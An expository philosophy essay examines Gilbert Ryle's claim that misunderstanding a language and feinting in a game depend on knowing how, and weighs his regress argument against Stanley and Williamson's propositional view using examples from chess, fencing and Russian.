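# Whether misunderstanding a language or feinting in a game requires knowing how

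## Ryle's two examples and the two questions they raise

Knowing how is knowledge of how to do something, such as play chess or speak Russian. Knowing that, or propositional knowledge, is knowledge of a fact, such as that Sussex is an English county. English uses the same verb for both, and they are alike in some ways. In *The Concept of Mind*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) noted that people learn how to play an instrument much as they learn that something is so, and forget how to tie a reef-knot as they forget that the German for "knife" is *Messer*. But nobody believes how to prune trees, and although one can ask for a person's grounds for accepting a proposition, it makes no sense to ask for the grounds of someone's skill at cards.

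Ryle (1900–1976) held the Waynflete Chair of Metaphysical Philosophy from 1945 and edited the journal *Mind* from 1947 to 1971 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gilbert Ryle*). In his book, he argued against what he called the Official Doctrine, the view descending from Descartes that a mind is a private, non-spatial thing whose workings only its owner can observe. He also argued against the "intellectualist legend" that accompanies it, the view that an action is intelligent only because the agent first considers some truth about how to act.

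Near the end of the book's second chapter, Ryle briefly remarks that misunderstanding is a by-product of knowing how, and that feinting exploits the way a competent onlooker reads a performance. A feint is an action whose opening the agent intends others to mistake for the start of a different action. Both remarks seem to make error and deception depend on mastery of the practice in which they occur. "Mastery" here means whatever a competent speaker or player has, and leaves open what kind of knowledge that is.

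### The passage

The remarks close "Understanding and Misunderstanding" (pages 51–60 of the 1949 edition), a section on how one person understands what another says and does. The philosopher Rowland Stout points out in *What you know when you know how someone behaves* that Ryle rejects two accounts of this which closely match later theories. According to the first, now called theory theory, people interpret others by applying a psychological theory and inferring hidden states of mind from behaviour. According to the second, simulation theory, they recreate the other person's thinking in their own heads. Ryle instead explained understanding in terms of knowing how. On his account, a spectator follows a game of chess because he has some competence at chess, though this claim has difficulties of its own.

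An account of understanding has to allow for understanding badly, and Ryle turned to this in the last two pages. He began with the example of a boy who knows some of the counties of England and not others. The boy cannot partly know that Sussex is one of them. Knowing how to play chess does come in degrees, since an ordinary player knows the game fairly well and a champion knows it better but still has much to learn. Understanding comes in degrees too, so the ordinary player can partly follow the champion's tactics. This matters for misunderstanding because the people who misunderstand very often have only partial mastery, as learners do.

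Ryle's second example is a card-player whose opponents misconstrue his tactics. The manoeuvre they attribute to him is possible in the game, though it is not his, and only someone who knew the game could have seen it in his play. Ryle gave no details, but suppose a bridge player leads a low heart. Her opponents conclude that she holds several hearts and hopes to establish the suit, when it is her only heart and she hopes to trump the next round. Both are ordinary reasons for such a lead. A guest who has never played cards would have no such plan to attribute to her, rightly or wrongly.

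Ryle's next example comes from language. He held that a person must be at least a partial master of Russian to make the *wrong* sense of a Russian expression. Misunderstanding in this sense differs from plain incomprehension. The Russian word *zamok* means "castle" with the stress on the first syllable and "lock" with the stress on the second. A learner who hears that the lock is old and pictures a ruin on a hill has misunderstood. A passer-by who knows no Russian has not misunderstood, because he has made no sense of the remark at all. Ryle's condition is weak in that it requires only some mastery, and a few months of lessons might be plenty.

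Ryle then generalised: "Mistakes are exercises of competences." The claim is puzzling, and ten pages later *The Concept of Mind* appears to contradict it. Discussing when a lapse is a person's own fault, Ryle wrote that making mistakes is a failure to exercise knowledge how, "not an exercise of competence". His example is a boy who can tie a reef-knot but carelessly produces a granny-knot. Ryle thought that asking whether the boy was intelligent and well trained enough to get it wrong would be as silly as asking whether someone's teeth are strong enough to break on a nut.

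Ryle did not reconcile the two statements, but they can both be true if a mistake can happen while someone exercises a competence without being what the competence is for. The learner of Russian uses real competence when he picks out *zamok* from what he hears, recognises it as a noun he has met, and fits it into the sentence. He shows no competence when he gets the stress wrong. Still, the boy with the rope could have tied the right knot had he paid attention, whereas a beginner whom nobody has told about the stress could not have done better. The beginner's error comes from a lack of knowledge rather than a failure to use what he knows.

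A misreading can happen without any shortcoming in the reader. The speaker or agent may be careless or cunning, or everyone may show due skill but what an onlooker has seen so far could belong to two different undertakings. Ryle's example is again a knot. The first ten motions in tying one knot may be identical with the first ten in tying another, just as one set of premisses may suit two conclusions. An onlooker who wrongly names the knot at the tenth motion may have judged acutely and on good grounds, and his only fault is that he spoke too soon. He could make this mistake because he knows knots, whereas someone ignorant of them would have seen a person fiddling with a rope.

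"Feinting is the art of exploiting this possibility," Ryle added, without elaborating. A fencer might start a thrust at the shoulder, draw the parry, and then strike at the hip. The first movement could begin either attack, and the fencer counts on the opponent to take it for the more likely one.

Ryle ends the passage by rejecting as absurd the idea that people might always misconstrue one another. He argues that nobody could learn to misconstrue except in the course of learning to construe, which includes learning not to misconstrue.

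### Two questions

The claim that misunderstanding is a by-product of knowing how raises two separate questions. The first is whether misunderstanding and feinting require mastery of the practice. The second is whether that mastery is knowledge of facts or a practical competence, meaning an ability to do an activity well by applying its standards while doing it. Ryle held that such competence is not a kind of factual knowledge.

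In the dispute about the nature of mastery, intellectualism (or the propositional view) is the claim that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that, and anti-intellectualism is the claim that it is not. In the usual formulation of intellectualism, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, a person knows how to swim if and only if she knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way in which she herself could swim. This requires less than the "legend" Ryle attacked, in which the agent silently consults a proposition before every intelligent act. A present-day intellectualist can instead say that people act on facts they know without stopping to consider them, as someone leaving a room turns the doorknob without thinking about how doors open.

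An intellectualist can therefore accept everything Ryle said about who is able to misunderstand, because the mastery each example requires is, as far as the example shows, knowledge of facts. The bridge players know that people often lead a low card from a long suit but not that this player has only one heart, and the two together explain why they misread her. The learner knows that *zamok* means "castle" but not that moving the stress turns it into "lock". The fencer knows that opponents tend to parry a thrust that starts in a certain way.

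The remark about Sussex suggests an objection to this move. If misunderstanding requires only partial mastery, and nobody can partly know a fact, then mastery cannot be knowledge of facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reply by Carlotta Pavese, who defends intellectualism. A person can know in part who came to a party by knowing that some of the guests came and lacking the corresponding facts about the rest, and such knowledge seems to be entirely propositional. Knowing in part how to speak Russian could likewise be knowing some of the many propositions that together answer the question of how one speaks it. Ryle himself allowed partial knowledge of a *body* of facts, as with the boy and his counties, so the reply needs only the further assumption that a language or a game is such a body for the person who has mastered it. That assumption is large, but nothing in the examples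 of the card-player and the learner refutes it.

Ryle's case for a practical competence rests on other arguments. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, his presidential address to the Aristotelian Society, Ryle (1945) described a stupid chess-player who memorises every rule and maxim a clever opponent can give him and still plays stupidly. That argument, if it works, does not depend on whether anyone ever misreads a move. One could also agree with Ryle that mastery of Russian is a practical competence and yet think that someone who knows no Russian can sometimes misunderstand a Russian phrase.

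### Feints are intentional and misunderstandings are not

Ryle set his two examples a few lines apart, which makes them look more alike than they are. A person feints on purpose, and can do it well or badly. A fencer feints badly if she starts the false thrust too slowly or commits so much weight to it that she cannot recover, and she can improve with practice. Earlier in the chapter, Ryle listed feinting with talking sense, tying knots and sculpting as activities in which the movements an observer sees are themselves the intelligent performance. His clown is a similar case. The clown trips and tumbles as clumsy people do, but on purpose, after much rehearsal and at the right moment, and the audience applauds his skill at seeming clumsy.

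According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nearly all parties to the debate accept a principle that covers such cases: if someone does a thing intentionally, she knows how to do it. The principle is limited to intentional action because a person can do something reliably without knowing how. In an example the encyclopedia takes from Katherine Hawley, Susie tries to annoy Joe by smoking. Joe does not mind the smoke, but he cannot stand her tapping on the cigarette packet, which she does without noticing. Susie reliably annoys Joe whenever she tries, yet she does not know how to annoy him. Similarly, a footballer whose habitual stagger sends defenders the wrong way without his realising it deceives them but does not feint.

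So whoever feints knows how to feint. This helps answer the question of dependence, but knowing how to feint is not obviously the same as having mastered fencing, and the principle doesn't specify how much of that mastery a feinter needs. Nor does it specify what kind of knowledge is involved. Some intellectualists even use it to support their own view, arguing that acting intentionally requires knowing that certain means will serve one's end, which is knowledge of a fact.

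Misunderstanding falls outside the principle because nobody misunderstands on purpose. A witness who deliberately twists a lawyer's question has understood it well enough and is pretending otherwise. Nobody can misunderstand skilfully either. When Ryle called the premature onlooker's misinterpretation acute, he was praising it as an attempt to read the performance, and he would have praised it in the same way had it been correct. So the learner's misunderstanding of the remark about the lock does not imply that he knows how to misunderstand Russian, and by Ryle's own account of mistakes in *The Concept of Mind*, no such competence exists. If any mastery lies behind his error, it is an imperfect knowledge of how to *understand* Russian.

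The claim about misunderstanding therefore needs more argument than the claim about feints. The fencer knows how to do the very thing she does, but the learner is supposed to know how to do something he failed to do, and it takes an argument to show that getting a sentence wrong requires any ability to get sentences right. Ryle's remark about learning is the closest he comes to such an argument in the passage. It makes a strong case that nobody could misconstrue everything, since a person who had never learned to construe would have no readings to get wrong. It does not show that everyone who misunderstands a Russian sentence must know some Russian, because they might have learned to construe in another language.

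## Ryle's view: mistakes and feints exercise a practical competence

Ryle thought that someone who learns to construe Russian sentences or chess moves acquires a practical competence. He explained this competence by starting with things that perform well without it. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a drilled circus seal does its tricks flawlessly, yet nobody calls either intelligent. According to Ryle, an intelligent agent meets a standard and also applies it. She tries to get the thing right, notices when she has slipped, and builds on what worked. If he was right, a person makes a mistake, in the full sense, only where she has some grasp of what getting it right would be.

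### A disposition with many kinds of exercise

Ryle classed this competence as a disposition. Glass is brittle if it would shatter when struck, even if it never breaks. Brittleness and a smoking habit are single-track dispositions, which show themselves in much the same way every time. Other dispositions show themselves in many different ways. Ryle remarked that Jane Austen had to put the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* into many situations to show what kind of pride she had, because no one type of action would have shown it.

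For Ryle, knowing how is a multi-track disposition. A person who knows how to tie a clove-hitch exercises the knowledge in tying one, but also in imagining the knot, teaching it, spotting a clumsy turn in someone else's attempt, and working out which slip produced a bad knot. Ryle includes following a performance as well as giving one. The bridge players who misread the lead of a low heart therefore use the same knowledge as when they choose a lead themselves, and they need no special faculty for discerning what the leader is thinking.

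Ryle distinguished such competences from habits partly by how people acquire them. Drill produces habits, as when a recruit learns to slope arms by repeating the motions until he can do it without thinking. Training includes drill but adds criticism and example, which develop the pupil's own judgment. The recruit needs training to shoot well or read a map. Each habitual performance is a copy of the last, whereas a trained person adjusts what she does according to how earlier attempts went. Ryle's mountaineer, crossing icy rocks in the dark and a high wind, tests his footing and keeps any new trick that works, so he teaches himself to walk there as he goes. In his 1945 address, Ryle added that the trained recruit, unlike the seal, "learns what mistakes are and how to avoid or correct them".

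A person can apply a standard without being able to state it. Ryle described a boy who learns the rules of chess by heart and at first recites them as he plays. Soon he makes the permitted moves without reciting the rules, and protests when his opponent makes a forbidden one. He may eventually forget the wording, and then he can teach a beginner only by moving the pieces correctly and cancelling the beginner's false moves. Another boy might learn the game without ever hearing the rules, by noticing which of his moves the other players let stand. Ryle held that both boys know how to play, and that someone who can recite every rule but cannot make the moves does not.

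The example shows that a player can know a rule without being able to put it into words, but not that the boy knows no facts about chess. An intellectualist can say the boy knows that knights move like *this*, which he shows by moving one. Ryle dismissed the related suggestion that such a player knows the rules "implicitly", but the example alone doesn't justify dismissing it.

### Telling a mistake from an accident

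A competence is a disposition, so nobody can tell from a single act whether someone has it. Ryle imagined a drunkard at the chessboard who makes the one move that upsets his opponent's plan. The spectators put this down to luck if most of his other moves break the rules or have nothing to do with the position. They also ask whether he would make the move again in the same position, whether he would applaud it in someone else's game, and whether he could explain it or describe the threat to his king. They don't need to know what passed through his head as he moved. Ryle treated a soldier's bull's-eye the same way. If it was skill, the soldier can get near the centre again when the wind strengthens or the target moves, and he can advise the man next to him.

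Ryle used this test on successes, but it works equally well on failures. Suppose a sober club player attacks her opponent's queen with a knight and overlooks a pawn that can take it. Her other moves are legal and fit together. She can say what the knight was for, she sees the trouble as soon as the pawn moves, and she would have noticed the same blunder in a friend's game. The drunkard might make the same move and lose his knight to the same pawn, but he had no attack in mind and would not see what had gone wrong. What else each of them can and would do makes her move a mistake that exercises a competence and his a random failure.

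For Ryle, a parrot's noise does not even amount to a failure. His parrot squawks "Socrates is mortal" just after someone has stated premises from which this follows. Nobody credits it with logic, and nobody would have accused it of a fallacy if it had squawked that Socrates was immortal. *Gilbert Ryle's adverbialism* (Jackson 2019) quotes a later passage in which Ryle wrote that a complete novice at spelling "cannot even make mistakes" and that infants in the cradle commit no miscalculations.

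The test also helps with the learner of Russian who hears that a lock is old and pictures a castle. If the speaker then mentions a key, the learner may well see his error, and he can say which word misled him. A visitor with no Russian might picture a castle too, perhaps because the speaker was pointing at a hill, but he has guessed at the speaker's meaning rather than misinterpreted the word. Competences come in degrees, however, and Ryle never said how many of these further capacities a person must have before a failure counts as a mistake.

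Ryle's contrast between skill and habit is of limited help here. He called habitual action "automatic", and Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting automatically*, points out that the word has two uses. It can explain how someone does a thing well without attending to it, or it can explain a slip, as with William James's man who goes to dress for dinner and absent-mindedly undresses and gets into bed. Hertzberg argues that Ryle's dichotomy depends on running the two uses together. The objection matters because many mistakes are slips. A fluent speaker of Russian who has been reading about castles all morning may hear the wrong *zamok* out of inattention. Her reading of the word was automatic, so on Ryle's contrast it looks like mere habit. But she would correct it at once, and judged by what else she can do, it is the error of a competent speaker. Ryle can keep this test and give up the sharp division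 between skill and habit.

### The regress argument

An intellectualist could accept nearly all of this, and put the club player's ability to explain, criticise and correct down to the many facts she knows about chess. Ryle's main argument against such a view is that it leads to an infinite regress. In its best-known form the argument has four premises:

1. Whoever does something intelligently employs knowledge of how to do it.
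2. Knowing how to do something is knowing a proposition about how to do it.
3. To employ knowledge of a proposition, a person must contemplate that proposition.
4. Contemplating a proposition is itself something that people do intelligently or stupidly.

The second premise is the intellectualist's own. Together, the premises imply that a player who makes a good move must first contemplate a proposition about chess. To do that intelligently, she must first contemplate a proposition about how to contemplate, and so on without end, so she could never begin. Ryle compared this to a world where nobody could get a loan because nobody had any money. Because people do play chess intelligently, he concluded that the second premise is false.

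Ryle defended the fourth premise by asking why a hero about to rescue a drowning man does not think of a cooking recipe. The hero has to consider a relevant maxim out of thousands, and a silly person might consider the wrong one.

The usual reply attacks the third premise with the philosopher Carl Ginet's doorknob example. *Gilbert Ryle on Propositions, Propositional Attitudes, and Theoretical Knowledge* (Tanney, 2017) quotes a 1975 passage in which Ginet wrote that he opens a door "quite automatically", without formulating any proposition, and in doing so exercises his knowledge that one can open it by turning the knob and pushing. If he is right, the regress never starts.

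Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson developed this into a dilemma in *Knowing How* (2001), the article that reopened the debate. They stated the first premise without the word "intelligently", so that it covered whatever a person does. That version is plainly false, since people digest food without knowing how to. To make it true, they restricted it to intentional actions. The regress then continues only if contemplating a proposition is an intentional action, and Ginet's door example shows that people often use knowledge without any such action. If "contemplate" instead meant an unintentional process that accompanies every use of knowledge, the third premise would be true, but the first would no longer apply to contemplating, and the regress would stop.

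Stanley later complained that the intellectualist legend was a straw man, because no sensible person believes it. Kremer (2017) replies in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context* that two philosophers whose books Ryle owned, G. F. Stout and Susan Stebbing, had defended very similar positions in print. This clears Ryle of inventing his opponent, but it doesn't help him against an intellectualist who, like Stanley, rejects the third premise.

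#### From contemplating to employing

A second form of the argument does not rely on contemplation. It keeps the first two premises and replaces the others with the claim that employing a proposition can itself be done intelligently or stupidly. The first premise then implies that a person who employs a proposition intelligently must know how to employ it. The second implies that this is knowledge of another proposition, which she must also employ, so the regress starts again. Ryle had this version in mind when he said that a soldier does not become a shrewd general by endorsing Clausewitz's strategic principles. The soldier must also be good at applying them, because general principles cannot cover every detail of a particular battle.

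A fencer planning a feint may know that opponents tend to parry a thrust at the shoulder, but she still has to see that this opponent is about to do so and then make a convincing thrust. Ryle said of boxing that a "Hamlet of the ring" might be a brilliant theorist but would still be an inferior fighter.

Ginet's door example is a weaker reply to this version. As Tanney reports, the philosopher Will Small grants that a person can act on knowledge of a fact without thinking of it, but points out that the person probably knows several ways of opening a door, some of them stupid in the circumstances, such as shoving it open when a child is asleep on the other side. Even after choosing well, the person may carry out the choice well or badly. Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017), in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, conclude that the regress threatens any account on which propositional knowledge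 is enough for intelligence, whether the agent contemplates the proposition or only manifests it in acting.

An intellectualist can reply by denying that employing knowledge is a further act beyond opening the door, or by saying that automatic mechanisms, themselves neither intelligent nor stupid, select the relevant fact and apply it. Kremer traces an early version of the second reply to Ian Gallie's 1948 response to Ryle. Small objects that the intellectualist set out to explain what makes an action intelligent, and that having an unintelligent mechanism select and apply the fact leaves this unexplained.

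The regress is a fair objection to anyone who hopes to explain intelligence entirely by knowledge of facts. It has less force against someone who claims only that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Ryle assumed that a skilled player can exercise her skill without a second skill of exercising skills. If she can exercise knowing how directly, he needed to explain why she cannot exercise knowledge of facts directly too. His reason was that a person can have all the facts and still play stupidly. This is a separate argument, and the regress does not refute intellectualism without it.

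#### Intelligent performances that nobody intends

One can also object to Stanley and Williamson's restriction to intentional actions, because people do some intelligent things without intending them. Suppose a chess-player studying the board notices a trap. She was looking on purpose, but she could not have intended to notice that particular trap unless she already knew it was there. Noticing it is still to her credit, and a duller player would have missed it. The same is true when the right maxim comes to mind at the right moment.

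A defender of Ryle can therefore put "intelligently" back into the first premise, so that it covers every intelligent performance, intended or not. Contemplating a proposition might then be unintentional and still require knowing how to do it, which removes one half of the dilemma. The other half remains, because an intellectualist can say that the player noticed the trap because she knew certain facts about chess, and that she did not have to contemplate them first. To answer this, the defender has to rely on the premise about employing knowledge.

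The regress must take this wider version to cover misunderstanding, since the learner does not decide to hear *zamok* as "castle". A regress limited to intentional actions would cover the fencer but not the learner. The version about contemplation also fits the learner badly, because listeners following ordinary talk have no time to consider propositions about Russian. The relevant performance is his attempt to understand, which can be intelligent or careless even though he does not control its outcome.

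Not every misunderstanding supports Ryle's view. Our learner had never heard that the stress matters, so ignorance of a fact explains his error. Suppose a classmate has learned the rule and scores full marks when tested on it, but still hears "castle" in conversation. She knows the rule but fails to apply it. Her teacher could add that the rule also applies in conversation, and she might fail to apply that too. This kind of error suggests a competence beyond the facts she has learned. An intellectualist will answer that she knew the fact and was merely slow to retrieve it, much as people who know a colleague's name may fail to recall it when they meet her.

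### The pupil who cannot infer

Ryle's purest example of someone who has the facts but cannot use them comes from Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. In Ryle's retelling, a pupil understands an argument's premisses and its conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows. Suppose the premisses are that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man. The teacher adds that if these premisses are true, then Socrates is mortal. The pupil accepts this new proposition but still does not see that Socrates is mortal. So the teacher adds that if the premisses *and* the new proposition are true, Socrates is mortal. The pupil accepts this too, but however many such propositions the teacher adds, he never draws the conclusion.

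According to Ryle, the mistake was to treat a rule of inference as an extra piece of information. Knowing the rule means being able to move from acknowledging some facts to acknowledging others, and a person shows this ability by arguing validly and catching fallacies. The case avoids the dispute about premise three because the pupil has contemplated every proposition the teacher gave him.

It is convincing evidence that reasoning takes more than accepting propositions. Whether the missing element is a kind of *knowledge* is harder to settle. Ryle wrote that "the dull reasoner is not ignorant", only inefficient. An intellectualist might agree, and say that the pupil lacks a basic power to draw inferences, which a person needs before he can use any knowledge. She could then deny that this power is what people mean by knowing how to do something. Ryle would reply that it is ordinary English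 to say a sharp pupil knows how to argue.

Carroll's pupil makes no mistake in the argument because he draws no conclusion, just as the passer-by makes no mistake about a Russian remark he doesn't understand at all. A classmate who concludes that Fido is a man because all men are mortal and Fido is mortal has done worse in one way, since he now believes something false. But he has begun to draw conclusions from premisses, and a teacher can show him where he went wrong.

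### What Ryle meant by a disposition

Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing Ryle took a competence to be. Stanley and Williamson attribute to him the view that knowing how is an ability, and that an ability is "a complex of dispositions". In his later book *Know How* (2011), Stanley more specifically reads Ryle as identifying each mental capacity with a very long list of dispositions to purely physical behaviour. Jackson quotes the earlier statement and thinks it quite wrong. But Ryle's own words give it some support, since *The Concept of Mind* calls a skill "a disposition, or complex of dispositions". The dispute is about whether Ryle's dispositions are all of one kind.

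Bäckström and Gustafsson argue that skills are not the same kind of disposition as sugar's solubility. Ryle compared a lump of sugar dissolving, a bird migrating and a soldier obediently fixing his bayonet. Each description reports an event and connects it with a disposition, but only the third implies that someone has learned lessons and not forgotten them. Bäckström and Gustafsson take this to be a difference of category, meaning that different questions make sense in each case. We can sensibly ask a skilled person when she learned her skill and who taught her, even if she turns out to be a prodigy who needed no lessons, but it is absurd to ask this of sugar. They also show that Stanley misquoted Ryle. Ryle wrote "This point", referring to his own view that an intelligent agent thinks what she is doing. Stanley replaced those words with "[The intellectualist point]", which makes Ryle appear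 to reject a view he accepted.

Kremer and Small also place Ryle between two extremes. In the early twentieth century, "anti-intellectualist" described writers such as the psychologist William McDougall, who traced much of human conduct to instinct and impulse. Kremer argues that Ryle would have opposed them as much as he opposed the intellectualists. In Kremer's reading, knowing how is a capacity to get things right that does not depend on deliberating first. Small's *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How* (2017) argues that Ryle cared more about explaining action than about classifying knowledge.

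Jackson departs further from the usual reading. She takes Ryle to hold that knowing how is a special kind of action, in which a person keeps adjusting what she does in response to success and failure in a partly new situation. A student driver who tries to park in a tight space and fails badly may therefore exhibit knowing how. Jackson accepts the odd consequence that her toddler, who is still working out how to brush her new molars, knows how to brush her teeth, while an adult going through the usual routine does not. Her reading makes good sense of learners' mistakes, but it is hard to reconcile with Ryle's plain statement that knowing how is a disposition, which people have even when asleep.

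The choice of reading affects what counts as a mistake. A chess player who falls for the same opening trap every week is disposed to fall for it. If her knowledge of chess were simply the sum of her dispositions at the board, it would include this one, and nothing in the sum would mark it as a defect. If her knowledge is instead a capacity to get things right, it involves a standard that she falls short of every week, however regular her behaviour. Ryle describes the intelligent agent as someone ready to detect and correct lapses, which fits the second reading much better. That reading also allows both of his remarks about mistakes to be true.

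This reading explains skill in terms of learning, judgment and criticism, but explaining these soon requires the notion of skill again. Bäckström and Gustafsson acknowledge this circularity and think it is to be expected among equally basic concepts. A critic who wanted to know what a competence consists in may still feel that she has learned only which words go together.

U. T. Place, a philosopher of mind who admired much else in the book, counted the distinction between knowing how and knowing that among Ryle's failures. In *Ryle's Behaviorism*, Place (1999) objected that Ryle had contrasted knowing how only with knowing that and overlooked knowing what, when, where, who and why. On his account, each of these phrases indicates a question that the person can answer correctly, and knowing how is unusual only because a person can answer "How does one do this?" with a demonstration. Place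 suggested that speakers eventually stopped requiring even that the person be able to demonstrate on request, and "knowing how" came to mean simply being able to do the thing.

Place's complaint was about grammar, and he did not deny that practical ability differs from knowledge of facts. Intellectualists also rely on the grammar he described when they say that to know how is to know the answer to a question. His account shows that one can accept the grammar and resist their conclusion, provided that a demonstration can count as an answer without stating a fact. In his terms, a boy who ties a granny-knot when asked to show how to tie a reef-knot has given a wrong answer, even if he could have described the right knot perfectly. Hertzberg adds a reason for caution about the English phrase "knowing how". German, Swedish and Finnish have no single expression that covers both being able to do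 a task and knowing how it is done, so the English phrase may join two things that other languages keep apart.

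## The propositional view: mastery is knowledge of facts about how to act

Stanley and Williamson (2001) took the English phrase "knows how" as evidence of what knowing how is. They argued that "Marie knows how to play the piano" works like "Marie knows where her piano is", and that both sentences report knowledge of a fact. In *Know How*, Stanley (2011) extended this into a general theory of skill. He wrote that when people learn to swim, they learn facts about swimming, and that they know how to swim solely because they know those facts.

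The view grew out of a dispute about language. In the late 1990s Stanley was arguing that knowing a word's meaning is knowing a fact. The philosopher Michael Devitt had argued that it is knowing how. Stanley replied in a footnote that, on every account linguists had given of questions embedded in sentences like "Marie knows how to play", knowing how was knowledge of a fact. He sent the paper to Williamson, who already held a similar view, and they wrote the 2001 article together. A learner's grasp of a Russian word is therefore closer to the original dispute than swimming, the usual example.

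On the standard analysis, S knows how to do A if and only if, for some way *w*, S knows that *w* is a way in which S herself could do A. "For some way" comes before "S knows" because knowing that some way exists is not enough. Most people know that there is some way to build a cathedral clock, but they don't know of any particular way that it would work. Someone who does know of such a way need not be able to describe it. She may be able to identify it only as "like this", while doing it.

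### The argument from grammar

The linguistic argument for this analysis has three steps:

1. In "Marie knows how to play the piano", the words "how to play the piano" are an embedded question, like "where to find an Italian newspaper" in "Marie knows where to find an Italian newspaper".
2. When "knows" comes before a question, the sentence is true just in case the person knows a fact that answers the question. Marie knows where to find an Italian newspaper if she knows, say, that the station kiosk sells them.
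3. So Marie knows how to play the piano just in case she knows a fact that answers the question "How could Marie play the piano?"

The phrase "how to play" is ambiguous in two ways. The unstated player may be Marie or people in general, and the phrase may mean how one *could* play or how one *should*. *Knowing How* (Cath 2019), a survey that shares its title with the 2001 article, explains how Stanley used the second ambiguity. A ski instructor may know how to do a trick that she has never managed herself. According to Stanley, she knows how one should do it, but not how she herself could. The analysis covers only the second kind of knowledge. It also requires knowing only one answer, since a person who has a single recipe for pasta knows how to make pasta.

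Some philosophers reject the first step. They take "how to play the piano" to name a way of playing, much as "what I was given" in "I ate what I was given" names some food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several tests that count against this reading. One uses the verb "believe", which can be followed by a phrase that names something but not by a question. We can say that a patient believes what the doctor told her, but not that she believes how to swim.

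This test also weakens Ryle's observation that we don't speak of believing how to prune trees. We don't speak of believing where to find an Italian newspaper either, and knowing where to find one is plainly knowledge of a fact. "Believe" can't be followed by any such question, so the oddity of "believing how" is no evidence about skill in particular.

Other languages cause more trouble. In French one says *Marie sait nager*, literally "Marie knows to swim", with no word for "how". Stanley replied that the sentence contains an unpronounced question word. That reply does not work for Russian, where the verb *umet'*, "to know how", takes an infinitive and never a question or a "that" clause. Pavese's *Skill in Epistemology II* discusses a Russian sentence that the philosopher Andreas Ditter used to make this objection. In it, John *znaet kak* ("knows how") to play the piano but *ne umeyet* ("does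 not know how") to play it. The first verb, *znat'*, is the one Russians use for knowing facts. If both verbs attributed the same knowledge to John, the sentence would contradict itself, but Russian speakers find it acceptable.

Pavese answers that the first half of the sentence is about how one plays the piano and the second is about how John himself could play it. The two halves would then be consistent, and *znaet kak* might still have another reading on which it means the same as *umeyet*. She adds an example from Italian, which usually allows both a bare infinitive and an infinitive with *come*, "how". *Maria sa prendere suo padre*, with the bare infinitive, would mean that Maria knows how to grab hold of her father. To say that she knows how to deal with him, an Italian speaker has to add *come*. So at least in Italian, speakers can use an embedded question to report practical knowledge.

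This removes the apparent counterexample but does not explain *umet'* itself. Pavese argues that a sentence with *umet'* is true exactly when its English translation is true, and that the English translation reports knowledge of a fact. A Russian philosopher could reverse this argument. "Marie knows how to swim" is true exactly when *Marie umeyet plavat'* is true, and nothing in the grammar of the Russian sentence suggests a question or a fact. The intellectualist therefore needs a reason to treat English grammar as the better guide. Russian usage does not clearly favour Ryle either. Russians ordinarily say that someone has mastered Russian with *on znaet russkii*, which uses the verb for knowing facts, although they also use that verb for knowing a person. Pavese thinks that the best case for intellectualism is not linguistic.

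Harmon and Horne (2016), in *Evidence for anti-intellectualism about know-how from a sentence recognition task*, ran two experiments on the ordinary concept of knowing how. They measured it indirectly, with a recognition task, rather than asking people what knowing how is. In tasks of this type, people read a text and later judge whether particular sentences appeared in it. Readers sometimes "recognise" a sentence that was never there because it expresses something the text made them think, so their mistakes are a clue to how they understood the text. Harmon and Horne concluded that people's concept of knowing how is closer to having the right skills or abilities than to knowing facts.

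An indirect measure stops people from simply repeating a theory they have heard. But it picks up what they associate with knowing how, and they might associate it with ability because the two usually occur together. The result therefore cannot show that knowing how is an ability, though it is still awkward for intellectualists who rely on the ordinary meaning of "knowing how."

### The argument from intentional action

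Intellectualists have another argument, which does not depend on any particular language. It starts from the principle that anyone who does something intentionally knows how to do it. Many theorists of action, including Alvin Goldman, add that acting intentionally involves having a plan, which includes a belief about the means to one's end.

Feinting fits this description well. The fencer who starts a thrust at the shoulder believes it will draw a parry and leave the hip open. She may never put this into words, but without some such belief the same movements would not be a feint. If she meant to hit the shoulder, saw the parry coming, and switched to the hip, her opponent would make the same mistake and she would score the same point. But she would not have feinted, because she chose the hip only after starting the thrust.

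The argument supports intellectualism only if acting intentionally requires knowledge of a means, not just a belief about one. The philosopher John Gibbons imagined a person who has to defuse a bomb and happens to cut the right wire. She has not defused it intentionally, and a plausible explanation is that she did not know that cutting this wire was a way to do it. If so, everyone who acts intentionally knows both how to do the action and some means of doing it. Intellectualists say that the two kinds of knowledge always occur together because knowing how consists in knowing the means.

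Feints complicate the step from belief to knowledge. A beginner might assume, for no good reason, that her opponent will parry high, and be right. Like the person with the bomb, she succeeds by luck, so perhaps she does not intentionally deceive him. But she feints on purpose, and would have done so even if he had ignored the false thrust. A person can therefore feint with a mere belief about what this opponent will do, although she must presumably know some simpler things, such as how to start a thrust.

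Pavese uses a chess example to argue that being able to follow rules is not enough without the right belief. Miriam, who has been blind since birth and is brilliant with numbers, has never heard of chess. She learns a set of algebraic rules that are a translation of the rules of chess. She then regains her sight, sees a chessboard, and finds that she can match her rules to the pieces in two ways, one of which gives chess and the other a game in which the king and queen swap roles. Miriam can follow either set of rules, but she cannot set out to play chess until someone tells her which one is chess. Pavese concludes that until then she does not know how to play it.

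John Bengson and Marc Moffett invented a skater, Irina, for a similar purpose. Irina wrongly believes that a jump called the salchow starts from the front outside edge of the skate. A neurological abnormality makes her move differently from how she thinks she is moving, so whenever she tries the jump, she unknowingly does it correctly. Yet she does not know how to do a salchow. Carter and Czarnecki, in *(Anti)-Anti-Intellectualism and the Sufficiency Thesis*, reply that the success is not due to any ability of *hers*. They compare her to a man with a hidden device in his head that gives him correct beliefs about the temperature. In both cases the mechanism is reliable but cut off from the rest of the person's psychology.

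That reply suits Ryle, who required an intelligent agent to notice and correct her slips. Irina would "correct" a perfect salchow into a bad one if she could see what she was doing. Miriam is a better case for the intellectualist. She can notice and correct every breach of her rules, and what she lacks seems to be a plain fact about which of the two games is chess. Still, this shows only that a chess player needs to know some facts, not that she needs nothing else.

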